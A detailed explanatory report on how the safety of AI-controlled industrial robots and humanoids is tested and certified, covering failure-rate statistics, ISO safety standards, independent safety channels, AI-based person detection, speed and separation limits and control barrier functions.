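| 1,000 | 8.3 hours | 0.3% | 8.6 a day |
| 10,000 | 3.5 days | 0.03% | 6 a week |
| 100,000 | 35 days | 0.003% | 1 every 12 days |
| 1,000,000 | 347 days | 0.0003% | 1 every 116 days |

So after 1,000 perfect trials, the robot could still fail about 8.6 times a day. If it fails once during the test, the bound rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and the testers need roughly 1,600 trials to get the bound that 1,000 perfect trials would have given.

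These numbers are manageable for dropped housings, because a plant can run a robot for a month, count the drops and decide whether the cost is acceptable. Injuries have to be far rarer. Performance level d (PL d), which robot safety functions commonly have to meet, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. The same formula works with hours in place of trials. To prove by testing alone that a learned model could perform such a function at PL d, a plant would need 3 divided by 0.000001, or 3 million hours, without a dangerous failure, which is about 342 years of continuous operation for one robot.

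Even this assumes that the trials are independent, and on a production line they often aren't. Suppose 1,000 successful picks came from 20 bins, and failures usually come from something that affects a whole bin, such as shinier plastic from a new supplier. The test is then closer to 20 independent trials than 1,000, and about 14% of future bins could still cause failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a method for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent.

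The model also has to stay the same. Strictly speaking, the count restarts at zero after any update to the model or change to the software that smooths its commands before they reach the motors. The test conditions have to be representative too. A test that runs only during the day shift, with a clean lens and trained staff, is weak evidence of how the robot will perform on a night shift with temporary workers. It also doesn't cover later changes to the hardware and setup, which sharply reduced success in the simulation study by Cui and colleagues.

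The formula also holds only if the testers notice every failure. Even a large number of trials is of little use for safety if they record the wrong outcome. If the testers on the SO-101 arm had recorded only whether each package reached the box, the four trials in which a package slipped or fell would have counted as successes.

### Ways to shorten the test

Testing one robot for 342 years is impractical, and engineers who work on self-driving cars face the same problem on a larger scale. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) notes that showing a rate below one death per billion hours takes several billion hours of operation. It lists some alternatives, such as using simulation, concentrating on dangerous scenarios, or measuring near misses instead of waiting for accidents. A company with many robots can also pool their operating hours.

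A data centre can run thousands of virtual robots at once and collect 3 million hours quickly, but the bound would then apply only to the simulated robot. If the simulator smooths out impacts or contains no people, more hours won't correct that. Simulation is better at finding faults than at proving their absence. For example, if a simulated arm speeds up when its image freezes, engineers have a good reason to check the real one.

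Simulation can still count towards an argument that has other support. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state how confident they are before testing and then make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that. Suppose the target is a failure rate of b, and the assessors start with confidence θ that the true rate is no higher than ε, which is lower than b. In the worst case, a good robot has a rate of exactly ε and a bad one has a rate just above b. After T hours without a failure, the odds that the robot meets the target are:

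odds = θ / (1 − θ) × e^((b − ε)T)

If b is one failure per million hours and ε is one per ten million, assessors who start out 90% confident reach 95% after about 830,000 clean hours, or 95 robot-years instead of 342. Assessors who start out only 50% confident need about 3.3 million hours, which is no improvement. The benefit therefore depends on the initial confidence, which, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, should reflect how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be sound. Learned robot controllers are too new to have much of a track record, and good results in a simulator can't replace one.

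Fleet data come from real operation, so they avoid many of the problems of simulation. If GXO and Apptronik eventually run 1,000 humanoids in warehouses, as they hope to, the robots could accumulate 3 million hours in 125 days of continuous work. But people would be working near the robots before this evidence existed.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests a reasonable answer, using the Airbus A320 as its example. By then the A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand. Those tests could not justify confidence in the aircraft's whole working life, but they only had to justify the first six months with a small fleet. If those months passed without a failure, that experience supported the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing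 Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes Bishop and colleagues' formal version of this argument for self-driving cars, in which each stage of deployment has to support a prediction for only a limited period ahead.

A robot company could do much the same by starting with a few fenced cells and adding sites as the record grows. But aircraft of one type are much more alike than robot cells. One customer's robot may handle cardboard boxes under steady light while another's handles oily metal next to a window, so hours from the first are only weak evidence about the second. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an old record should count in a new setting. In its example, the assessors begin with 80% confidence, and 200 clean scenarios in the new setting raise it to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it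 to only 89.9%, and further old evidence adds almost nothing. The example also assumes that the new setting is probably no riskier than the old one, which a company moving its robots from fenced cells to shared floors could not assume.

Testing by scenario saves by far the most time, because most cycles pose no danger and repeating them is a slow way to learn about injuries. Suppose a worker's hand is in the bin during one cycle in 10,000, and the robot can hurt someone only then. Testers could stage that moment with a dummy hand. To show a rate below one injury per million hours, they would need about 36,000 injury-free trials, which would take 12.5 days at 30 seconds each.

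That is an enormous improvement on 342 years, but the calculation assigns no risk to anything the testers failed to imagine. If the robot can also throw a part across the aisle, or trap someone against a bench that moved last week, the 36,000 trials do not measure that risk. The testers also have to know how often hands enter the bin. If it happens ten times as often as they thought, the injury rate they can rule out is ten times as high. A dummy hand that always enters from the front is also a poor model of a person reaching in sideways to grab a fallen housing. Scenario testing is well worth doing, and the list of scenarios should now include frozen cameras, but the value of the result depends on how complete and realistic that list is.

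Near misses are more frequent than accidents, so testers can measure their rate sooner, but it is hard to estimate the accident rate from it. In the driving data that *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* uses, the rate at which human drivers had to take over from the software differed from the rate of deaths by five orders of magnitude. When two rates are that far apart, an estimate of one from the other can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A falling number of near misses is encouraging, but it doesn't establish an accident rate of one in a million.

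A plant can avoid much of this problem by relying less on the model for safety. If equipment that doesn't depend on the VLA reliably stops the arm before it can reach a worker's hand, tests of the VLA no longer have to rule out that injury. They mainly have to show that the VLA packs housings well enough, which a month of trials can do.

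## Safety functions that do not depend on the AI model

Safety engineers assume that a robot arm may make any movement its motors allow, and they rely on the independent safety channel to stop it before it can reach anyone. They seldom try to prove that the robot's program is harmless. This approach suits a vision-language-action model (VLA) well, because the model can propose any movement as long as the channel can always stop the arm. Safety then depends on how reliable the channel is and which accidents it can't prevent.

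### From a broken light beam to a stopped arm

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) divides a safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction. Suppose the cell that fills trays with housings has a fence on three sides and, on the fourth, a light curtain, which is a row of infrared beams between two posts. When a worker reaches through, the curtain detects the broken beam and switches off its output signals. A safety controller evaluates those signals and switches off its own outputs. In the reaction, two contactors (heavy-duty relays in the arm's power supply) open, the motors lose power, and spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints. The arm stays off until someone has checked that the area is clear and pressed a reset button.

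Any of these parts can fail. A contactor's contacts can weld together, for example, so that current keeps flowing after the controller has switched the contactor off. The cell therefore has two contactors in series, and either can cut the power alone. ISO 13849-1 sorts such structures into categories B, 1, 2, 3 and 4. In category 3, no single fault disables the safety function. In category 4, the safety function must also keep working when undetected faults accumulate.

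Redundancy helps little if faults go undetected. If one contactor welds shut, the other still stops the arm, so the plant could run for years without anyone knowing that the backup is gone. The safety controller therefore checks that both contactors have opened and blocks the restart if either hasn't. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such checks detect.

Two identical contactors in one cabinet can also fail together, because the cabinet overheats or both came from a bad batch. ISO 13849-1 addresses these common-cause failures with a checklist. Designers earn points for measures such as separating the wiring or using different technologies, and they need at least 65 out of 100. A parallel standard, IEC 62061, instead uses an estimate of the fraction of dangerous failures that affect both contactors, and 10% is a cautious assumption. If each contactor fails dangerously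 once in 10 million hours, then at 10% both would fail from a common cause once in 100 million hours, however good the diagnostics are.

### Adding up the failure rates

PFHD is the average probability per hour that a safety function fails dangerously. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, take their reference values from a Siemens example of an emergency stop, in which pressing a button cuts the power to a machine. The emergency stop's three subsystems are all category 4 or equivalent, and diagnostic coverage is at least 99% for the button and the contactors.

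| Subsystem | Parts | PFHD |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller (2 × 10⁻⁹), input module (1 × 10⁻⁹), output module (2 × 10⁻⁹) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.36 × 10⁻⁹ |

The values add because the stop fails if any one subsystem fails. (Siemens's own total, 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, differs because of rounding.) ISO 13849-1 converts the total into a performance level (PL). PL d requires a PFHD below 10⁻⁶ and PL e below 10⁻⁷, so this emergency stop meets the PL e limit by a factor of more than ten. Its PFHD corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or 15,500 years.

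Nobody tested a button for 15,500 years. Engineers calculate these figures from data on the parts. For a contactor, the calculation starts from the number of operations after which 10% of a sample have failed dangerously, known as B10D:

mean time to dangerous failure = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year)

If a contactor has a B10D of one million operations and the cell stops 20 times a day, the contactor's mean time to dangerous failure is about 1,370 years. Redundancy and diagnostics improve on that. A VLA can wear out the safety channel even though it is not part of it. If it repeatedly exceeded a monitored speed limit and stopped the cell 200 times a day, the contactor's figure would fall to 137 years.

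This method can't produce a PFHD for the VLA itself. Contactors wear out in ways their makers can measure on a test bench, and one behaves much like the next. If a model mistakes a hand for a housing, the cause isn't wear, and the model will probably repeat the mistake on similar images. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) defines such a fault as a systematic failure, which engineers can eliminate only by changing the design or a process around it. Conventional software has systematic failures too, but engineers write it to a specification, whereas a learned function comes mostly from its training data.

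Even for hardware, the PFHD is not accurate to three digits. Under IEC 62061, the same emergency stop has a PFHD of 1.24 × 10⁻⁸, about 70% higher, because that standard's method gives the two contactors a value five times as high. The PFHD also covers only equipment failing to do its job, not whether the button is within reach or a light curtain is far enough from the arm. An emergency stop works only if a person presses it, so the standards treat it as a supplement to automatic protection.

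### What changed in ISO 10218 in 2025

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot makers and Part 2 is for integrators. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 edition with the 2011 edition.

The old edition generally required PL d for every robot's safety functions. The new one divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a manipulator of at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Its safety functions need only PL b, or SIL 1 under IEC 62061. All other robots are Class II and need PL d or SIL 2. The median collaborative arm in the survey by Kube and colleagues has a top speed more than four times the Class I limit, so the lighter requirement will probably apply to few factory arms.

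The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because whether an arm is safe to work beside depends on the application. Part 2 now covers the whole "robotic application", which includes the workpieces and the task program. A conventional robot's task program is a file that the integrator can read, whereas a VLA's is partly an instruction that a worker types shortly before the robot acts. The integrator can't review that instruction in advance, but can limit what the robot may handle and where, and rely on safety functions to enforce the limits on motion.

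Two of the newly listed safety functions, stopping-time and stopping-distance limiting, make sure that the arm can always halt within a set time or distance. This is useful when nobody knows in advance how fast an AI model will swing a load. Makers of robots without these functions have to measure stopping performance at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach.

The 2011 edition did not cover cybersecurity. Makers and integrators must now assess cyber threats and protect the control system against unauthorised access. Software safety settings, such as the boundary of the zone where the arm may move, need a checksum, a short code calculated from the settings that reveals whether anyone has changed them. An attacker who can move that boundary doesn't have to fool the AI. Protecting the settings matters more when the planner runs in the cloud, because it needs a network connection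 into the plant. A matching checksum confirms only that the settings are the approved ones, so it can't detect a boundary that was wrong when someone approved it.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

The standard EN 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine.

| Stop category | What happens | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | Off |
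| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and can hold it there | On |

A category 0 stop needs the fewest components to work, since it doesn't rely on motors or software. A category 1 stop keeps the arm under control while it slows down. A category 2 stop makes restarting easy, but something then has to check that the arm stays still. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes this check as a safety function called monitored standstill.

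Removing power creates its own hazards. A raised arm can sink, and a vacuum gripper can drop its part. ISO 10218 now requires the arm to hold a safe position when the power fails, and mechanical solutions such as spring-loaded brakes are well established. The right way to stop also depends on the job, and *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) advises plants to approve exit states for autonomous robots in advance.

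These safety functions are not enough for a two-legged robot, which falls if its motors lose power in mid-stride, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Its safe state is standing still, which requires power, working sensors and a balance controller. Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap, because ordinary machine safety assumes that a machine without power is harmless.

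### The Unitree G1 behind a light curtain

Ding and colleagues built a cell around a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, to find out how much of a humanoid's safety chain existing standards can cover. The robot walks between two stations along a conveyor in a workspace of about 3 by 1.5 metres, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. The conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guards the open side.

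Detection and evaluation use certified industrial components: the light curtain, an emergency-stop button, a fail-safe input module and a fail-safe controller. If someone interrupts the light curtain or presses the button, the controller sends a stop command over an industrial wireless network. The command uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that adds sequence numbers, checksums and a time limit to each message so that safety signals can travel over an ordinary network. The robot must also stop if no valid message arrives within the time limit. It may move again only after someone manually acknowledges the stop.

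A software controller on the G1's own computer receives the command and tells the robot's balancing software to come to a stand, but no contactor cuts the robot's power. That computer isn't safety-rated hardware, and nobody has established how often the balancing software fails or how many of its faults would be detected. The reaction subsystem therefore has no PFHD, unlike the certified contactors in the emergency-stop example, which had one of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Without that value, the whole chain can't have a PFHD either. Ding and colleagues haven't yet calculated the PFHD of the other two subsystems for this cell, though standard methods would allow it. They also gave the robot a laser scanner that stops it in front of obstacles, but rightly left it out of the safety argument.

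The paper cautiously describes the stop as resembling category 1, but it seems closer to category 2 because the motors need power for as long as the robot stands.

The timing budget shows how much of the response depends on the uncertified part.

| Step | Time | Basis | Can existing standards cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Data sheet | Yes |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configuration | Yes |
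| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms | Measurement | Yes |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before the time limit expires | Measurement, configuration | Yes |
| Robot's computer handles the command | 5–20 ms | Measurement | No |
| Robot reaches a balanced stand | 300–1,000 ms | Video | No |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, but that total assumes a normal wireless delay of 39 milliseconds. A message can take up to 192 milliseconds before the robot treats the connection as lost, which would raise the total to 1.27 seconds. The uncertified part accounts for 80% of that time.

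The difference affects where the curtain has to go. The placement standard assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, at which a person covers 1.8 metres in the shorter time and 2.0 metres in the longer one. Both distances are large for a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres, so the curtain has to be well outside it or the robot has to keep away from the open side. The curtain needs a further margin because hands can reach through the beams before it detects them, and because the robot may be walking towards the person.

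Ding and colleagues report results for one kind of trial, a loss of communication. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged a network cable and stopped the safety controller, three times each. The G1 came to a balanced stand all 12 times, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as 22% with 95% confidence. The slowest stop took slightly longer than the 1.2 seconds budgeted for a lost connection, so the one-second figure for reaching a stand may not be a maximum.

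A walking humanoid can lose its balance if it brakes as fast as possible, which is usually the right way to stop an arm. If the stop command comes while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down before it can stand still, so the light curtain has to be far enough away to allow for this slowest case. The balancing software then has to keep working for as long as someone is nearby, whereas a clamped brake holds an arm still without power or software.

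Ding and colleagues cite a learned monitor by Sun and colleagues that may help. It predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before the robot loses that ability. But its output is a probability and does not provide the failure data that a performance level requires. For now, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting walking speed, keeping stop commands infrequent and physically protecting people in case the robot falls. A wheeled humanoid that stays upright without power avoids the problem of falling when power is cut.

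ISO 25785-1, a standard in preparation, will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

### Three uses of AI in safety

TR 5469 covers three relationships between AI and safety functions. AI can carry out a safety function, for example by recognising a person and stopping the arm. A safety function without AI can protect people from AI-controlled equipment, as the light curtain does in the housings cell. Engineers can also use AI to design and develop a safety function.

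The technical report also proposes usage levels, which depend on how much influence the AI has. The robot examples here are illustrative.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in a robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make decisions automatically | Camera model that stops the arm for a person |
| A2 | In the safety system, unable to make decisions automatically | Model that looks for signs of a failing sensor |
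| B1 | Development only, for a function that can make decisions automatically | Language model that drafts the rule for stopping |
| B2 | Development only, for a function that cannot | Language model that drafts a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | VLA that causes frequent safety stops |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Well-separated planner that schedules orders |

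Existing safety methods apply at level D of TR 5469, where the AI has no effect on the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) assigns this level to a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread. The forecasts inform the operators, while a separate emergency shutdown with conventional logic provides the safety function. A VLA may not qualify for level D, because it directly controls the machine that the safety function has to stop. TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A VLA that frequently exceeds speed limits fits that description, so the integrator should estimate how often the safety function will stop the robot before deciding that the model is irrelevant to safety.

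Level A1 is much harder to justify. TR 5469 lists several obstacles, including the lack of a specification to test against, limited test coverage and conditions that drift over time. Some safety standards forbid AI in safety functions. Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the dilemma in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025). After an accident today, people would ask why he had risked using AI, but one day they may ask why he hadn't used it, if it would have prevented the accident.

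The testing company Nemko points out that TR 5469 offers guidance, not requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, shows that the requirements cover much the same three uses and supplement existing safety standards. ISO/IEC registered the project in May 2024. The comment period on a draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, Part 3, and the hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October. A supplier can follow the draft but can't yet claim to meet a published TS 22440.

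### Letting AI detect people

AI could be useful inside the safety function. A light curtain can't distinguish a worker from a cardboard box, so it stops the robot for both. An AI system with cameras could track people across a whole room and slow the robot only when someone is close.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype with two identical RK3588 boards, which are inexpensive computers with a built-in AI processor. Each board runs its own person detector on camera images. The robot works at full speed when a person is far away, slows down when the person comes closer, and stops when the person is inside a minimum distance. A language model helped turn the text of ISO 13849-1 into a rule for that distance, but only at the design stage. The boards monitor each other's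 signals and supply voltages, and if one fails, the other continues to detect people while the failed board restarts.

In 10,000 detection cycles across three scenes, the prototype's longest delay from camera to decision was 57.66 milliseconds. The boards detected a stalled AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds. A faulty sensor took about 2 seconds to detect because Huang and colleagues had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time, so protection depends entirely on the other board until the fault is detected.

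Duplication protects much less well against the detector's mistakes. Two boards running the same model are likely to miss the same person, such as someone in dark overalls crouching behind a pallet. Comparing voltages won't reveal this common-cause failure. Huang and colleagues measured delays and equipment faults but don't report how often the detector misses people, which a plant would most need to know.

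If workers enter the zone ten times an hour and the detector must overlook fewer than one entry per million hours, by analogy with PL d, it must miss fewer than one entry in 10 million. By the 3/n rule for trials without failures, demonstrating this would take about 30 million staged entries without a miss. The comparison is loose because PL d formally concerns the reliability of the safety system's parts and treats design faults separately. But a fast detector on redundant hardware is clearly only part of what a certifier would need. Huang and colleagues describe their work as a path towards category 3 and PL d, and don't claim full certification.

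NVIDIA has a larger effort called Halos for Robotics. Its IGX Thor computer contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clocks and connections, which NVIDIA describes as SIL 3 capable. A builder could therefore use it in a SIL 3 system, but a robot does not reach SIL 3 just by containing it. The underlying operating software has certificates from the car industry, and robotics developers can get early access to it.

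In one of NVIDIA's examples, autonomous forklifts load trailers. A forklift's own safety sensors can mistake the trailer walls for obstacles and slow it to a crawl. NVIDIA's design uses AI and cameras in the building to track people and vehicles. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras show nobody in the loading area, the system switches off the forklift's onboard protection. If a worker steps into the area, or a monitor detects that steam or poor light has degraded the images, the system switches the protection back on. The safety island makes the final decision.

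This use of AI requires far more trust than using it to add an extra stop. The forklift's ordinary sensors can still stop it if an additional camera misses a worker, but when those sensors are off, nothing else in the design will stop the forklift if the building cameras miss someone. The isolated processor doesn't solve this, because it can only act on the AI's output. TÜV Rheinland, an independent testing body, has inspected the safety concept, which is a much earlier step than certifying a working installation.

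Agility, which makes humanoid robots, is building NVIDIA's platform into its system for detecting people. NVIDIA's own accredited inspection lab is examining the design before an outside certifier does. NVIDIA also leads the group that is writing TS 22440. Its expertise is valuable, but it has a commercial interest in what the specification will allow.

Mantis Robotics' MR-1 arm can move at up to 10 metres per second and slows down when its built-in sensors detect something nearby. *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (Mantis Robotics, 2026) reports that the certification company SGS Fimko has certified all of the arm's safety functions to PL d. Mantis markets the arm as "Physical AI", but describes the detection as range-based and doesn't identify any learned model among the certified functions. The certificate is therefore good evidence that robots can work safely without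 fences, but it does little to show that AI can serve as a safety function.

| System | How it detects people | Outside assessment so far | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis MR-1 | Built-in range sensing | Certified to PL d | Already on sale |
| NVIDIA trailer loading | AI with building cameras | Safety concept inspected | Faster loading with people protected |
| Agility's Digit | System in development on NVIDIA's platform | Final certification still to come | Safe work near people |
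| Dual-RK3588 prototype | AI with two computers | None reported | Category 3 and PL d |
| Unitree G1 cell | Light curtain | Components only | Finding the gap in certification |

For most plants today, it is sensible to have a conventional sensor, such as a light curtain, trigger the safety stop and let AI add further stops or slow the robot earlier. If the AI misses a person, people are then no worse protected than they would be without it, as long as the plant hasn't moved the light curtain closer to the robot because it has added AI.

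### What the safety channel cannot catch

Every safety function deals with what TR 5469 calls "a specific hazardous event". Someone has to anticipate that event, and a sensor has to be able to detect it. The light curtain around the housings cell detects a person or object crossing its beams, and other functions may check the arm's speed and position, but a VLA can cause harm without triggering any of them.

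The AI model might make the robot fit the wrong part, or put a cracked medical device housing in the tray. Even a PL e safety function would not prevent the second error, because nobody has entered the cell and the arm has moved normally. Product inspection has to catch the cracked housing, which could harm a patient months later.

The robot can also handle something dangerous at an acceptable speed. If a worker drops an open utility knife into the bin, the model could misidentify it as a housing, and the robot could lay it blade up in the tray, where the next person reaches in. The gripper could also squeeze a can of solvent until it leaks. ISO 10218 includes the workpiece in the risk assessment, but the integrator assessed only housings and did not consider knives or solvent.

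The frozen-camera tests by Suh and colleagues show the limits of these safety functions. A speed monitor would have caught the runs in which the arm moved too fast, but neither a speed monitor nor a light curtain would react when the arm pushed another object aside. Pushing an empty tray aside delays the plant by a few seconds, but a heavy part near the edge of a bench may land on the foot of someone outside the cell. A light curtain can't stop a falling or thrown part, so the cell needs a solid guard wherever that could happen.

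Stopping the robot can also create a problem. Ding and colleagues note that interrupting a robot while it is handling something may leave the workpiece in an unknown state. A housing might be half in its slot, or hanging loosely from the gripper above the worker who has come to clear the fault. Someone still has to remove the part after the safety channel has stopped the robot.

Simple equipment can guard against some of these hazards. A scale under the bin can reject a load of the wrong weight, a gripper with a weak spring can't crush a can, and a coded connector can stop the arm from running with the wrong tool. But no simple sensor can recognise a knife among housings. A second AI model that inspects the bin might, and would be a worthwhile extra check, but the plant should still keep open blades away from the bin.

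## Limiting robot speed and distance near people

A light curtain stops the arm whenever someone reaches through it, even if the arm is at the far end of the cell. In a cell where workers come and go all day, it makes more sense for the robot to slow down as they approach and stop only when it has to. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) does this by keeping the robot slow enough to always halt before reaching a person.

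The cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a laser scanner to monitor two areas of floor. The robot runs at its normal speed while the outer area is empty, slows steadily as a person crosses it, and stops when the person enters the inner one. To size these areas, an engineer must know how fast the robot may move when someone is a given distance away.

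### How fast the robot may approach

Suppose a person walks straight towards the robot at speed v_h while the robot moves towards the person at speed v. The distance between them is d. It takes a reaction time T for the sensors, computers and brakes to respond, and the robot then slows at a constant rate a, so it needs a further v/a to stop. By that time:

- the robot has covered v·T while reacting and v²/(2a) while braking
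- the person has covered v_h·(T + v/a)

A margin C has to remain at the end, to allow for measurement errors and for a hand stretched out in front of the body. The robot is therefore slow enough if

v·T + v²/(2a) + v_h·(T + v/a) + C ≤ d

and the highest speed that satisfies this is

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T)² − 2a(C − d)) − a·T − v_h

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give this as the classical limit and use a = 2.5 m/s², T = 0.15 s, C = 0.25 m and v_h = 1.6 m/s. If the person is 1.5 metres away:

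v_max = √(2.56 + 0.14 + 6.25) − 0.375 − 1.6 ≈ 1.02 m/s

At that speed the robot travels 0.36 metres before it stops. The person covers 0.89 metres in the same time, so the result depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. Ding and colleagues note that the placement standard ISO 13855 assumes 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand, which lowers the robot's speed limit to 0.85 m/s. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that the person moves at only 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small, and calculates a separation distance of roughly 35 centimetres. Using 1.6 m/s would add 18 centimetres.

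According to Hartmann and colleagues, the separation formulas have moved from a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, to a binding annex of ISO 10218-2. The 2025 edition also ties speed and separation monitoring (SSM) more explicitly to functional safety, so the equipment that enforces the limit needs a performance level like any other safety function.

### What half a second of delay costs

The reaction time T includes every delay between a person's movement and the start of braking. Suppose a cloud model processes the camera images and signals the robot to slow down, and the network adds 0.5 seconds. T rises from 0.15 to 0.65 seconds, and the speed limit at 1.5 metres falls from 1.02 m/s to 0.16 m/s.

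| Distance to the person | Speed limit with T = 0.15 s | Speed limit with T = 0.65 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s | May not approach |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.41 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| 3.0 m | 2.08 m/s | 1.13 m/s |

At a total delay of about 0.78 seconds, a robot 1.5 metres from a person may not approach at all, because the person alone covers 1.25 metres in that time, which leaves only the margin. A plant could restore the robot's speed by keeping people further away, but at 1.02 m/s the extra half second of delay requires another 1.3 metres of floor on every side where people walk.

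The formula also needs the longest possible delay, not the average. If messages over an internet connection usually take 50 milliseconds but occasionally take three seconds, the calculation has to use three seconds, unless equipment in the cell stops the robot when a message is late. A cell with that equipment may as well use it to enforce the speed limit too.

A plant can still use a cloud planner or a slow vision-language-action model (VLA) if a local scanner and controller enforce the limit, because the planner's or model's delay then has no effect on T.

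### How a control barrier function changes a command

The SSM formula limits speed but does not provide a better direction. A robot that follows it rigidly will stand still for as long as someone is close, even if it could easily move around them. A control barrier function (CBF) can also change the robot's direction, because it alters commands just enough to keep the system inside a defined safe set.

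The designer starts by choosing a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. To keep a gripper at least 5 centimetres from a box, for example, h could be the distance between them minus 5 centimetres. Every command then has to satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −γ·h

where γ determines how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. With γ = 10 per second, the gripper may approach at 1 m/s when h is 10 centimetres, at 0.2 m/s when h is 2 centimetres, and not at all when h is zero. If h starts out positive and this condition always holds, h can never become negative. That is the core of the safety proof.

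At each step, a solver looks for the command closest to the one the AI model wanted:

safe command = the u that minimises ‖u − u_model‖², subject to the condition on h

If the model commands the gripper to move towards the box at 0.5 m/s when h is 2 centimetres, the solver reduces the speed towards the box to 0.2 m/s and can leave any sideways motion unchanged. The solver does not change a command that already satisfies the condition.

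Sometimes no command satisfies the safety condition, such as when a person walks towards the arm faster than it can retreat. The proof doesn't cover this case, so the designer has to choose a fallback. Parma and colleagues make the robot brake as hard as its motors allow. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes software that plans, in every cycle, the next short movement followed by a complete stop. The robot carries out the movement only if the whole sequence passes a safety check. Otherwise it performs the last stop that passed. This design is more careful because the robot always has a verified way to stop before it moves.

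### The UR10e experiment

Parma and colleagues combined speed and separation monitoring (SSM) with a control barrier function (CBF). Their barrier function h is the smallest distance expected between the robot and the person if the robot had to stop now, minus the margin C. The classical SSM formula assumes that the person keeps walking at a constant speed and that the two are closest once the robot has stopped. The new method uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict when the two will be closest.

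The robot was a UR10e arm mounted on the ceiling. A ZED 2 stereo camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, and a combined radar and camera sensor from Inxpect provided a second check of the person's position. The baseline controller applied the classical formula and could slow the robot but not move it off its path. Method I used the CBF to correct the motion and could move the robot off its path freely. Method II could slow the robot and also move it off its path, but only within a set limit.

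| Result | Baseline | Method I | Method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed in simulation | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Waypoints reached in simulation | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Average speed relative to plan, in simulation | 15% | Not applicable | 81% |
| Mean path error in simulation | Not measured | 3.8 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Mean path error on the real robot | Not measured | 2.3 cm | 1.1 cm |

Method II completed 19 times as many laps as the baseline, but only in simulations of 15,000 seconds (just over four hours) that replayed recorded human movement, so the experiment does not show how much more the real robot would produce. Method I completed 994 laps but missed over a third of its waypoints, which would leave many parts behind in a pick-and-place job, and Method II also missed 7%.

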